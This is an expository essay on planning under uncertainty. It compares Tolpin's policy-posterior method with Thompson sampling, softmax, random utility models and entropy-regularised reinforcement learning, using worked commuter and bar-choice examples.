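# Rewards as uncertain preferences: sampling actions from a posterior over policies

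## Decisions, policies and Thompson sampling

Planning and reinforcement learning study agents, such as people, robots or programs, that choose a series of actions and receive numerical rewards. In the standard theory, an agent looks for the rule for choosing actions that has the highest average total reward, then always follows it. In practice, many agents choose partly at random, and researchers disagree about the purpose of this randomness.

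A commuter can drive to work by the river road, which takes 20 minutes on average, or by the hill road, which takes 21. Her reward for a trip is minus the number of minutes it lasts. If average reward is all that counts, she should take the river road every day. Suppose she takes the hill road about one morning in four. She might be unsure of the two averages and want to check them, or unsure how much a minute matters to her. She might also value some variety in her route, or just be making a small mistake on those mornings.

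Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, bases a planning method on uncertainty about the agent's preferences. Each policy, or rule of behaviour, gets a probability that grows exponentially with its average total reward, and the agent acts by sampling from that distribution. This method and competing methods share terms from sequential decision theory and Bayesian statistics.

### States, actions and policies

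The usual model is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes everything about the agent's situation that is relevant to what happens next. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and the world then makes a *transition* to a new state, often with some chance involved. The agent receives a *reward* that depends on the old state, the action and the new state. An *episode* is one run from the initial state to the end, and the *horizon*, H, is its length. Tolpin counts the horizon in states visited, so an episode contains H − 1 actions.

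A *policy*, π, is a rule that says what to do in each state. A deterministic policy names one action per state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability to each action. The *expected return* of a policy is the average total reward that an agent collects in an episode when it follows the policy:

J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The expectation E averages over the random transitions and, for a stochastic policy, over the random actions too. A plain sum of rewards is enough here. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a problem of known, fixed length can do without one.

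The commuter can take the river road or the hill road. The river road takes 12 minutes to reach a bridge. On 80% of mornings the bridge is clear and the rest of the trip takes 5 minutes. On the other 20% there is a jam, and the rest of the trip takes 30 minutes if she waits or 20 if she takes a detour. The hill road always takes 21 minutes. She has two choices in each of two states, the start and the jam, so there are four deterministic policies. "River, and detour if there is a jam" has an expected return of −(12 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20) = −20. "River, and wait if there is a jam" has an expected return of −22. The two policies that start with the hill road both have a return of −21, because they differ only in what she would do at a bridge she never reaches.

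She can find the best policy by working backwards. At the jam, the detour (−20) is better than waiting (−30), so being in the jam is worth −20. At home, the river road is then worth −20 and the hill road −21. Bellman's equation, the basic tool of the field, states this step in general form. The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.

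The equation also shows that randomising cannot raise the maximum expected return when the agent knows the dynamics. The expected return from randomising in a state is a weighted average of the expected returns of the actions there, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The agent can therefore go through a stochastic policy from the last step to the first, replacing each random choice with the best single action, without lowering the expected return. It follows that a problem with a finite horizon and known dynamics always has an optimal deterministic policy. If two actions tie for best, mixing them gives the same expected return as choosing either one.

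The argument requires the state to include the number of steps left. Suppose an agent has two moves. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while "leave" gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Staying and then leaving gets a total of 4. An agent that doesn't know how many steps are left has to apply the same rule at both moves. It gets 2 if it always stays, 3 if it always leaves, and 3.125 on average if it leaves with probability 3/4. Randomness helps here only because it partly makes up for not knowing the number of steps left. If the state includes that number, the agent can follow the deterministic policy that gets 4, and no stochastic policy does better.

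### Beliefs and predictions

So far the commuter has known how often the bridge jams. Now suppose she has just moved to town and considers two hypotheses: the bridge is clear on three mornings in four, or on one morning in four. Before her first trip she gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. These probabilities are her *prior*. On the first morning the bridge is clear. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. The products are 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so her *posterior* is 3/4 for the mostly clear bridge and 1/4 for the mostly jammed one.

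Her forecast for the next morning weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, which gives 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. Statisticians call this forecast the *posterior predictive distribution*. A second clear morning moves the posterior to 9/10 and 1/10, and the forecast to 0.70. If she instead starts by treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of a success on the next try after w successes and l failures is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), a formula Murphy uses for slot machines that either pay or do not. That gives 2/3 after one clear morning and 3/4 after two.

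The posterior describes the bridge's long-run frequency, which is fixed, so with enough mornings it concentrates around one value. The posterior predictive distribution averages over the posterior to predict what happens tomorrow, and it stays spread out as long as the bridge itself is unpredictable. Tolpin's agent gets its action probabilities by the same averaging, with policies as the hypotheses and an action as the thing to predict.

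### Softmax and Thompson's rule

The simplest way to make choices random but sensitive to reward is the *softmax* rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule. If v(a) is the estimated value of action a, the agent chooses a with probability

exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(v(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. A τ near zero makes the best-looking action almost certain, and a very large τ makes all actions about equally likely. Only differences in value count, since a constant added to every v cancels out. Murphy gives worked probabilities for two actions at τ = 1. Values of 4.9 and 5.1 lead to probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, values of 4 and 6 to 0.12 and 0.88, and values of 1 and 9 to a practically certain choice. Under the cruder ε-greedy rule, where the agent takes the best-looking action except for a fixed share of uniformly random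 choices, the split is the same in all three cases: 0.05 and 0.95 for ε = 0.1.

With a gap of one minute and τ = 1, a softmax commuter takes the river road with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, which is roughly the behaviour described at the start. The formula does not include how much she knows, so the probability is the same on her second day in town as after ten years.

The other classic rule makes choices more or less random depending on how uncertain the agent is. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments, where doctors want to learn which treatment works better without giving too many patients the worse one. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers largely ignored the rule for decades, although several rediscovered it independently. Thompson's setting is now called the two-armed bandit, after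 the slot machine. An agent repeatedly picks one of two arms, each with an unknown average payout, and keeps a posterior for each arm's average. At every turn it draws one value from each posterior, picks the arm with the larger draw, observes the payout and updates that arm's posterior.

If the posteriors are Gaussian (bell curves), the choice probability has a closed form. Let the posterior means differ by d, and let each posterior have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two draws is then also Gaussian, with mean d and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The better-looking arm wins whenever that difference is positive, and this happens with probability

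Φ( d / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For d = 1 the probability is 0.76 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1 it is practically 1, with a chance of less than one in a trillion for the other arm. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, give the version for unequal uncertainties, in which the root of the two summed variances replaces σ√2.

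σ shrinks as the commuter gathers data. Suppose that trip times on each road have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and that she starts with no opinion about either road. After n trips on a road, her posterior for its average time has a standard deviation of 5/√n minutes. The table assumes that she has taken both roads equally often and that the estimated gap stays at one minute.

| Trips on each road | σ (minutes) | Chance of the river road, Thompson | Chance of the river road, softmax with τ = 1 |
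|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

After 25 trips on each road, her choices look almost the same under either rule. With more trips, Thompson sampling gradually stops being random, while the softmax rule stays as random as before. Psychologists use this difference to find out which kind of randomness people show. The model in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* predicts a subject's choice from several terms, including the gap in estimated value and the same gap divided by total uncertainty. The model is Thompson sampling if it uses only the divided gap, and a softmax-like rule whose randomness ignores uncertainty if it uses only the plain gap.

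Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of the rule. The agent draws a plausible *average* for each arm, not a single plausible payout. If the commuter instead imagined one trip on each road and took whichever was faster, the 5-minute variation between trips would affect every comparison, and her chance of taking the river road would stay near 0.56 however long she had lived in town.

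With three or more arms, Thompson sampling and softmax can assign different probabilities to the arms even at a single moment. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. The second and third arms both have estimated success rates near 0.4, so softmax would give them nearly the same probability. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the agent knows enough about the second arm to rule it out, while the third could still be the best.

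As Wang and colleagues point out, the arm with the highest posterior mean is guaranteed the largest share of picks only when there are two arms. If one arm's reward is known to be exactly 0 and two others have Gaussian posteriors with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, Thompson sampling picks the first arm 29% of the time and each of the others 35% of the time.

These percentages are also the agent's probabilities that each arm is the best one. This holds for Thompson sampling in general, because the agent draws values from its own beliefs and picks the arm that would be best if those values were true. Choosing each option with the probability that it is the right one is called *probability matching*, which Murphy treats as a synonym for Thompson sampling. In problems with many steps, the agent likewise picks a whole policy with the probability that it is optimal given the data so far, as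 *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) puts it.

Psychologists also use the term "probability matching" for the simpler habit of guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a light flashes red 60% of the time and green the rest, people who repeatedly guess the next color often guess red on about 60% of the trials. They are then right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while guessing red every time would make them right 60% of the time. A person who already knows the frequencies learns nothing from guessing green, so matching only lowers their accuracy.

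There are four competing answers to whether the commuter should ever take the hill road. In Tolpin's view, her randomness expresses uncertainty about her own preferences, and further trips do not remove it. In entropy-regularised control, the objective rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out her choices are, so she accepts a slower average trip for more variety. On the learning account, she takes the hill road because it might turn out to be faster, and she stops once she knows it is not. The fourth answer is that she should not randomise at all. If she is unsure what she wants, she can average over the possibilities and take the road that comes out best.

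## Rewards as uncertain preferences, and the case for sampling actions

Tolpin keeps the ordinary measure of a good policy, its expected return, and changes only what a planner does with it.

### The policy posterior

Each deterministic policy π first gets an unnormalised probability p̃(π), whose logarithm is the expected return:

log p̃(π) = J(π)

"Unnormalised" means that these numbers need not add up to one. To turn them into probabilities, the planner also needs a *base measure*, μ, which sets how much each policy counts before rewards come into it. The result is the *policy posterior*:

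P(π) = μ(π) exp J(π) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(π′) exp J(π′)

The sum in Z runs over all deterministic policies. Tolpin works with problems with finitely many such policies and weights them equally, so μ drops out of the formula. With infinitely many policies, the sum becomes an integral that requires a choice of μ.

Under equal counting, the odds between two policies depend only on the gap between their returns. A gap of one unit makes the better policy about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one, and a gap of five makes it about 148 times as probable. A policy with a higher return is always more probable, so the ranking of policies is the same as in ordinary planning.

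For the commuter's four policies, with one unit of reward per minute, the numbers are as follows.

| Policy | Expected return | exp J, relative to the best policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, detour if there is a jam | −20 | 1 | 0.534 |
| Hill (would detour at a jam) | −21 | 0.368 | 0.197 |
| Hill (would wait at a jam) | −21 | 0.368 | 0.197 |
| River, wait if there is a jam | −22 | 0.135 | 0.072 |

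The *marginal action rule*, p*(a|s), is the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution prescribes action a in state s. It is the sum of P(π) over all policies that prescribe a in s. At home, the two river policies give the river road a probability of 0.534 + 0.072 = 0.61. At the jam, the detour has probability 0.534 + 0.197 = 0.73.

That last figure is below 0.88 because the sum includes the two hill policies as well as the two river policies. The river policy with the detour is 7.4 times as probable as the one with the wait, so the river policies alone would give the detour a probability of 0.88. The hill policies never reach the bridge, so they are equally probable whatever they prescribe there, and including them moves the figure towards one half.

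### From preferences to actions

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Tolpin argues for acting on p* by interpreting rewards as uncertain preferences. In the standard theory, the commuter takes the river road whether it saves her one minute or eighty, so the size of the difference doesn't affect what she does. For Tolpin, rewards encode what the agent prefers, and a larger difference in reward means that the agent is more certain of the preference.

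An agent may be uncertain about its preferences. Tolpin regards each policy drawn from the policy posterior as the best one for some possible preferences, and its probability as the plausibility of those preferences. The agent can therefore draw a policy, take the action it prescribes in the current state, and draw again at the next decision. The February version calls this *recurrent Thompson sampling*.

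If there are finitely many actions, the agent does not have to draw whole policies. It uses each policy it draws in only one state, so what that policy prescribes in other states doesn't matter. The probability of taking action a in state s is the total probability of the policies with π(s) = a, which is p*(a|s), so drawing the action directly from p* gives the same behaviour. This is posterior predictive sampling, the same averaging that gave the forecast for tomorrow's bridge.

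The argument infers certainty about a preference from its strength, but someone can be certain of a weak preference. The commuter may be completely sure that she would rather save a minute and still care very little about it. A small gap makes the ranking uncertain only if something else in her preferences varies, or is unknown to her, by about as much as the gap. So the argument needs a source of variation, which the February version doesn't specify.

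The February version considers two other ways to act on the policy posterior. In one, the agent draws a policy at the start of an episode and keeps to it. In practice, it draws an action the first time it reaches a state and repeats that action on every later visit. When states recur, this can lead to very different results from drawing a new action on each visit.

An agent can also ignore the spread of probability across policies and follow the most probable one, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. The planner can reach it gradually by *annealing*, which means multiplying all rewards by a factor that grows during the computation until one policy has nearly all the probability. Multiplying the commuter's rewards by five already gives the best policy a probability of 0.99.

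Tolpin gives two reasons against annealing. Rewards are part of the problem's specification and express the agent's preferences, so rescaling them changes the meaning of the problem. Larger rewards also require different settings for the optimisation algorithm, which ties a modelling assumption to a technical detail. A variant keeps the rewards fixed and shrinks the penalty for departing from the base measure, using a temperature that falls from 1 to 0. Tolpin notes that this is formally equivalent to giving rewards more weight. The variant works for finding one good policy, but it discards the information in the absolute size of the rewards.

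The problem with optimiser settings is irrelevant to how an agent should act, because it concerns only one way of finding the best policy. Bellman's equation finds the commuter's best policy without annealing. The argument about preferences is more serious, but it should persuade only someone who already thinks the absolute size of rewards is meaningful. In the standard theory, a commuter has the same preferences whether she counts seconds or minutes, whereas in Tolpin's theory, counting seconds makes her practically certain which road she wants.

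The revision of August 2026 centres on p*, which it calls the "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty". It presents this as a new notion, defined as the stochastic policy obtained by averaging over the policy posterior. Thus p* is optimal by definition, and the revision does not derive it by maximising some quantity. Its expected return is slightly worse than that of the best policy. A commuter who follows p* takes 20.7 minutes on average instead of 20. An earlier paper explains why Tolpin does not count the difference as a mistake.

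### A choice of bar and a choice of breakfast

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, describe a woman who goes to the first of two bars on 55% of her evenings out and to the second on 45%. If the bars have different rewards, an agent that maximises reward goes to the better one every time, so rewards plus maximisation cannot describe her. The usual repair is to assume that Alice follows a softmax rule. Her choices then fix the difference between the rewards:

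r₁ − r₂ = log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

The difference in reward between two options is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Modellers often call softmax agents "approximately optimal", but Tolpin and Dobkin object to the phrase. The modeller made up the rewards to fit Alice's choices, so it is contradictory to fault her for failing to maximise them. On some evenings she wants people and loud music, and on others she wants to read a book over a drink.

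Bob's breakfast illustrates the same point. He eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, so the reward for eggs is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A planner that maximised this reward would serve him eggs every day, and Tolpin and Dobkin think he would be less happy with his diet.

The method also puts Alice's wish to meet Bob on the same scale as her taste in bars. The strength of the wish is the probability that she would go to Bob's bar if she knew which one he was going to and had no other preference. Suppose this probability is 0.9, which gives log-odds of 2.2, and Alice thinks Bob will go to the first bar with probability 0.55. The log-odds of her going there are then 0.2 + (0.55 − 0.45) × 2.2 = 0.42, so she goes with probability 0.60. If she maximised the same rewards instead, she would go to the first bar every time.

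From these cases, Tolpin and Dobkin conjecture that preferences are probabilistic by nature and that rewards are an indirect way of writing them down. On this view, the optimal behaviour is a whole distribution, and algorithms that maximise reward approximate it by returning only the most probable behaviour. They argue that even in games and trade, people invented the rewards because probabilistic preferences are hard to grasp. The 2026 paper works in the opposite direction, taking rewards as given and deriving probabilities from them.

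The breakfast example supports sampling less than it first appears to. If Bob's appetite changes from day to day and he can feel what he wants, his appetite belongs in the state, and the deterministic rule "eat what you feel like" suits him perfectly. Drawing his breakfast at random with a 60% chance of eggs would give him the wrong dish on 48% of mornings, which is worse than the 40% he would get from eggs every day. If he instead tires of repetition, yesterday's breakfast belongs in the state, and a fixed rotation would do. Random draws would give him eggs every day in about 3% of weeks.

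Tolpin and Dobkin can reply that Bob may have no hidden appetite for the choice to match, and that his preference may consist only of a disposition to choose eggs 60% of the time. If so, no deterministic rule respects that preference. The example cannot show whether Bob has such an appetite.

### Random utility

Psychologists and economists have a much older model of choices like Alice's, which supplies the source of variation that the February argument needs. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He assumed that the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks the sample whose impression is higher at that moment.

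In the simplest case, the two impressions fluctuate independently, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The person then chooses the better sample with the same probability that two-armed Thompson sampling chooses the better-looking arm. Here, however, σ measures how much the person's judgment fluctuates, and it need not shrink with experience.

Economists call this kind of model *random utility*. In McFadden's (1976) *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a person draws a utility function at random before each choice and then picks the option that maximizes it. Formally, one person who keeps redrawing is equivalent to many people with fixed but different tastes who each choose once. This makes precise Tolpin's idea that preferences could turn out in several ways, because each way is one draw of the utility function.

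McFadden also describes a different approach by the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 started from an axiom about the choice probabilities themselves. The axiom, *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same when other options become available. This implies that each option's probability is proportional to some positive score.

For policies, the score must be exponential if we also assume that the odds between two policies are a function f(d) of only the gap d between their returns. If one policy's return exceeds a second's by x, and the second's exceeds a third's by y, the odds of the first against the third are the product of the other two odds, so f(x + y) = f(x)f(y). The only increasing functions that satisfy this are f(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β. Tolpin's formula sets β = 1, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect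 as changing β.

Thurstone's and Luce's approaches coincide if the noise has a *Gumbel* distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution. A standard Gumbel variable G falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its most likely value is zero. Its mean is 0.58 and its variance is 1.65, according to lecture slides from the National Bureau of Economic Research, so its standard deviation is about 1.28.

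Now give each policy π its own independent Gumbel draw G_π, and let the agent follow the policy with the largest total U_π = J(π) + G_π. The total for π falls below u with probability

Pr(U_π ≤ u) = exp(−e^J(π) · e^(−u))

Differentiating with respect to u gives its density:

e^J(π) · e^(−u) · exp(−e^J(π) · e^(−u))

Policy π wins with a total of u if every other policy's total is below u. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. Write Z for the sum of e^J(π′) over all policies. The probability that π wins is then

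∫ e^J(π) · e^(−u) · exp(−Z · e^(−u)) du

with the integral running over all values of u. Substituting t = e^(−u) turns this into

e^J(π) · ∫₀^∞ e^(−Zt) dt = e^J(π) / Z

This is exactly the policy posterior when all policies count equally. If they do not, the agent adds log μ(π) to each policy's return before adding the noise. Counting a policy twice therefore has the same effect as adding log 2 to its return, or about 0.7 minutes for the commuter. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on her choices as making the noise ten times smaller.

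The derivation explains why a weak preference is also an uncertain one. When two returns differ only slightly, noise of a fixed size can easily reverse their ranking. The derivation also makes drawing from the policy posterior a case of Thompson sampling, since the agent draws a utility function and does what is best under it. But the draws stay equally variable over time, because nothing the agent sees reduces the noise.

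The exponential form depends on the shape of the noise. McFadden reports that, among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's formula. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) considers noise that follows the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with its long tail pointing down instead of up. This leaves the choice probabilities unchanged with two options but changes them with three. If one policy is one unit better than each of two others, an agent picks it 58% of the time with Gumbel noise and 62% of the time with mirror-image noise. An agent would need some reason to think that its preferences vary in one of these ways and not the other.

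The formula also has justifications that don't involve uncertain preferences. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites a derivation by Ortega and Braun in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. Choosing with exponential probabilities is the best it can do within that limit. On this account, the commuter takes the hill road because thinking harder is not worth the effort.

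*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the exponential rule as a model of noisy human choice, in which choices go from purely random to perfectly optimal as a single parameter grows. It lists random utility as a separate model and argues that neither kind of noise explains all the ways people fall short of optimal behaviour. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adopts the exponential rule for convenience and says that a clear argument for why an agent *should* follow it would be very valuable. The Gumbel derivation does not provide that argument, because it shows what an agent with fluctuating utilities would do but leaves open whether an agent that is merely unsure of its utilities should do the same.

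### Noise on whole policies

The derivation assigns each policy one noise term, which represents everything about the policy that the expected return leaves out. It does not add noise to individual rewards, such as the value of a scenic view or the annoyance of a queue. This distinction matters for policies, though not for a single choice between two roads.

The commuter's two hill policies show why. They lead to identical trips, so any preference about trips must rank them equally. With independent noise, they almost never tie. In one draw, "hill, and I would have waited at the bridge" may beat "hill, and I would have taken the detour" by two units, although she never sees the bridge. The utility functions behind the policy posterior therefore include preferences for the policies themselves, in addition to preferences about what happens when she follows them.

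Suppose instead that she is unsure only about how pleasant each road is, and that each road gets one independent Gumbel term. Both hill policies then share a noise term. At a jam the detour is always better than the wait, so the comparison is between −20 and −21 with one noise term each. She takes the river road with probability 0.73, compared with 0.61 when the noise was on policies.

The randomness of her choice also depends on what she is unsure about. If she is unsure only about how much a minute is worth to her, every draw multiplies all four returns by the same positive number, so the river road with the detour always comes out best and her choice isn't random.

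The two kinds of noise also scale differently with the length of the problem. A single Gumbel term has a standard deviation of 1.28 whether the policy runs for two steps or two hundred. If each of n steps had its own independent noise of that size, the total would have a standard deviation of 1.28 × √n, or about 18 for two hundred steps. So an agent that is unsure about every reward should be much less sure of how it ranks long plans than the policy posterior implies.

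Thurstone's original law allowed for shared noise by including a correlation between the two impressions, since a judge in a generous mood may rate both samples of handwriting above their usual level. McFadden describes an economic version in which people differ in how much they care about various attributes, so the values of options with similar attributes rise and fall together. An agent could apply this to planning by drawing a random reward function, finding the best policy for it with Bellman's equation, and taking that policy's action. It would still be sampling from uncertain preferences, but identical trips would always have identical values. However, its action probabilities would no longer have a simple formula like exp J(π)/Z.

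### Duplicate options

Independent noise leads to a well-known problem, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in a 1960 review of Luce's work. In McFadden's illustration, people offered a bicycle or a pony choose each half the time. They are then offered a second bicycle as well, which differs from the first only in colour and trim. People who wanted a pony still want one, so the plausible shares are 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle, but Luce's formula gives each of the three 1/3.

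Replacing the exponential with another function would not help. The pony and a bicycle tie when they are the only two options, so any rule that assigns each option a single value must give them the same value, and therefore equal shares when a second bicycle is added. McFadden concludes that no rule of this kind can avoid the problem without accounting for how similar the options are. The policy posterior with equal counting is a rule of this kind, since it depends only on expected returns.

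In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the effect on people choosing whole paths, which is as close as experiments have come to a choice between policies. They compared human choices with the rule that gives each path a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally short paths around it, one on each side, and took the left path 47.5% of the time. Another group saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right.

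The exponential rule predicts that the left path's share will fall to 23%, but the observed share was 41%. The researchers' own model divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are, and it predicts no change from 47.5%. With only 37 people in the second group, the data rule out 23% but cannot distinguish 41% from 47.5%. The data also describe what people do, so they bear on what an agent should do only if, like Tolpin and Dobkin, one takes people's choice frequencies to reveal their preferences.

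The commuter's two hill policies are exact duplicates. If they counted as one option, her probability of taking the hill road would be 0.24. Counting them separately raises it to 0.39.

Equal counting also affects problems with several decisions. A policy has to specify an action for every state, including states the agent will never reach, so equally many policies begin with each available first action. The probability of a first action therefore depends on the *average* of exp J over everything the agent could do afterwards, sensible or not. If the commuter could not wait at the jam, there would be one policy for each road, and she would take the river road with probability 0.73. Adding the option to wait, a foolish choice, lowers this to 0.61. The relative odds of two actions can therefore depend on irrelevant alternatives, even though the relative odds of two policies do not.

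The distortion becomes extreme with more decisions. Suppose the river road has no jams but has ten junctions, and each wrong turn adds two minutes to a trip that otherwise takes 20. The hill road has no junctions and takes 21 minutes. There are 1,024 policies for each road. Every hill policy takes 21 minutes, while most river policies include several wrong turns. Equal counting therefore gives the river road a probability of 0.009, although it has the fastest trip.

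If we instead count each distinct trip once, the 1,024 hill policies become a single trip and the river road's probability rises to 0.91. That number is also suspect, because part of the river road's advantage comes from having many slightly worse versions of the same drive. Comparing only the best trip on each road would give 0.73. In this problem, the choice of what to count affects the probability far more than the one-minute difference in reward does.

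Several remedies exist. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, let the noise of different options be correlated, because they found Luce's axiom quite unrealistic for many choices. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes an older alternative by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which a person picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Similar options then compete mostly with each other. Both kinds of model require the analyst to specify how similar the options are. The method in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* instead computes similarity from numerical representations of the options, and it provably ignores duplicates with identical representations.

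Tolpin's formula allows this kind of correction because μ can be any weighting of the policies. But a reward function doesn't specify which policies count as the same option, so somebody has to add that information separately. Counting every policy equally, as Tolpin does, is already one way of adding it.

### A posterior without data

A posterior normally comes from data, as the commuter's belief about the bridge did. The policy posterior involves no data, and exp J(π) is not the probability of any event, so one may object that Tolpin uses the word "posterior" only by analogy. Many related methods avoid this objection by conditioning on an invented observation that the agent behaved optimally.

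Tolpin declines to do this, answering that inference requires only an unnormalised density. The August version adds that the base measure is there only because a density must be defined relative to some measure, and is not meant as a prior to accompany a fictitious observation.

This is correct as a point about computation. Standard sampling algorithms use only the ratios between unnormalised probabilities, and physicists run them on models of gases and magnets without any data. But that does not make the resulting probabilities beliefs. If the commuter's belief about the bridge were wrong, observations on further mornings would correct it, whereas no observation can correct P(π), because it follows from returns that the agent already knows.

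Random utility gives the probabilities a clearer meaning. P(π) is the probability that π has the highest utility if utilities vary around the stated returns in the assumed way. Since this distribution describes the preferences before any evidence about them is observed, "prior" would be a more natural name for it than "posterior".

A posterior in the full sense requires evidence of what somebody wants. Tolpin and Dobkin compute one in their 2021 paper, using an example in which Alice sees Bob in the same bar three times in a row and infers how much he wants to meet her. Tolpin and Dobkin drew 100 values for the strength of his wish given three visits to the first bar and 100 given three visits to the second, then paired the draws. The value for the first bar was higher in 96 of the 100 pairs.

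## Randomness built into the objective

Unlike Tolpin's approach, entropy-regularised control, also known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, changes the objective used to judge policies. The objective includes both reward and how widely the agent spreads its choices over actions, so the best policy is stochastic.

### A price for variety

The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

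It is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and log 2, about 0.69, when the policy tosses a fair coin between two. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define the best policy as the one that maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

R + α H(π(·|s))

The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. As α shrinks to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. Multiplying α by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing all rewards by ten, so *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) leaves α out of most of its formulas. Tolpin sets α to 1 when comparing methods.

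In a single choice among actions with values v(a), the agent chooses probabilities p(a), which sum to one, to maximise Σ p(a)v(a) − α Σ p(a) log p(a). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot increase this objective, so v(a) − α log p(a) is the same for every action. This makes p(a) proportional to exp(v(a)/α), which is the softmax rule. The maximum value of the objective is α log Σ exp(v(a)/α).

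With α = 1 and roads worth −20 and −21, the commuter takes the river road with probability 0.73. Her average trip is 0.27 minutes longer than if she always took the river road, but she earns an entropy bonus of 0.58, so her objective is 0.31 higher.

For several steps, the same calculation goes backwards from the end of the episode:

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

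π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α )

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. It differs from Bellman's equation only in the second line, where a smooth function replaces the maximum. V includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects later, so the agent also steers towards states where it will have several good options. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that applying softmax to ordinary values randomises the current action but does not make the agent plan for variety later.

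The soft Bellman equation and the policy posterior can give very different probabilities, as the commuter's detour shows. Waiting at the jam takes her ten extra minutes, so under entropy regularisation she takes the detour with probability 0.99995. The policy posterior gives 0.73, partly because of the hill policies and partly because it multiplies the ten minutes by one fifth, the fraction of mornings with a jam. At home, entropy regularisation gives the river road a probability of 0.73, and the policy posterior gives it 0.61.

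The gap is much wider on the river road with ten junctions, where each wrong turn adds two minutes. Each junction adds log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 to the soft value of the river road, and the ten together add 1.27. The commuter therefore takes it with probability 0.91, while the policy posterior gives 0.009. Counting each distinct trip once also gave 0.91. The two agree whenever each action has only one possible outcome, because Q(s,a) is then the reward plus V(s′), and multiplying the action probabilities along a trip cancels every V except the first. The probability of a trip is therefore proportional to exp(total reward / α).

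Choices the agent will never face have no effect under entropy regularisation, but the problem of the second bicycle remains, because listing one action under two names still doubles its odds.

### Where the two methods agree

Tolpin's first worked example is a bandit with two actions and a single decision. Action i gives a reward of 1 with known probability rᵢ and 0 otherwise. Each deterministic policy is a choice of one action, so the policy posterior gives action i a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ). Entropy-regularised control with α = 1 gives the same probabilities.

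The agreement has a simple explanation. Among all distributions P over deterministic policies, the policy posterior with equal counting is the one that maximises

Σ P(π) J(π) + H(P)

by the same calculation that led to softmax. So the policy posterior is also the solution of an entropy-regularised problem, although Tolpin does not present it as one. Its entropy measures the spread over complete rules, including what they prescribe in states the agent never reaches. The usual entropy bonus measures the spread of actions in the states the agent visits. With a single decision, a rule is just an action, and the two entropies are equal.

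### Reasons for the bonus

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), entropy bonuses began in 1991 as a practical trick to stop learning programs from settling on one behaviour too early. The theory came later, partly from work on predicting what people will do.

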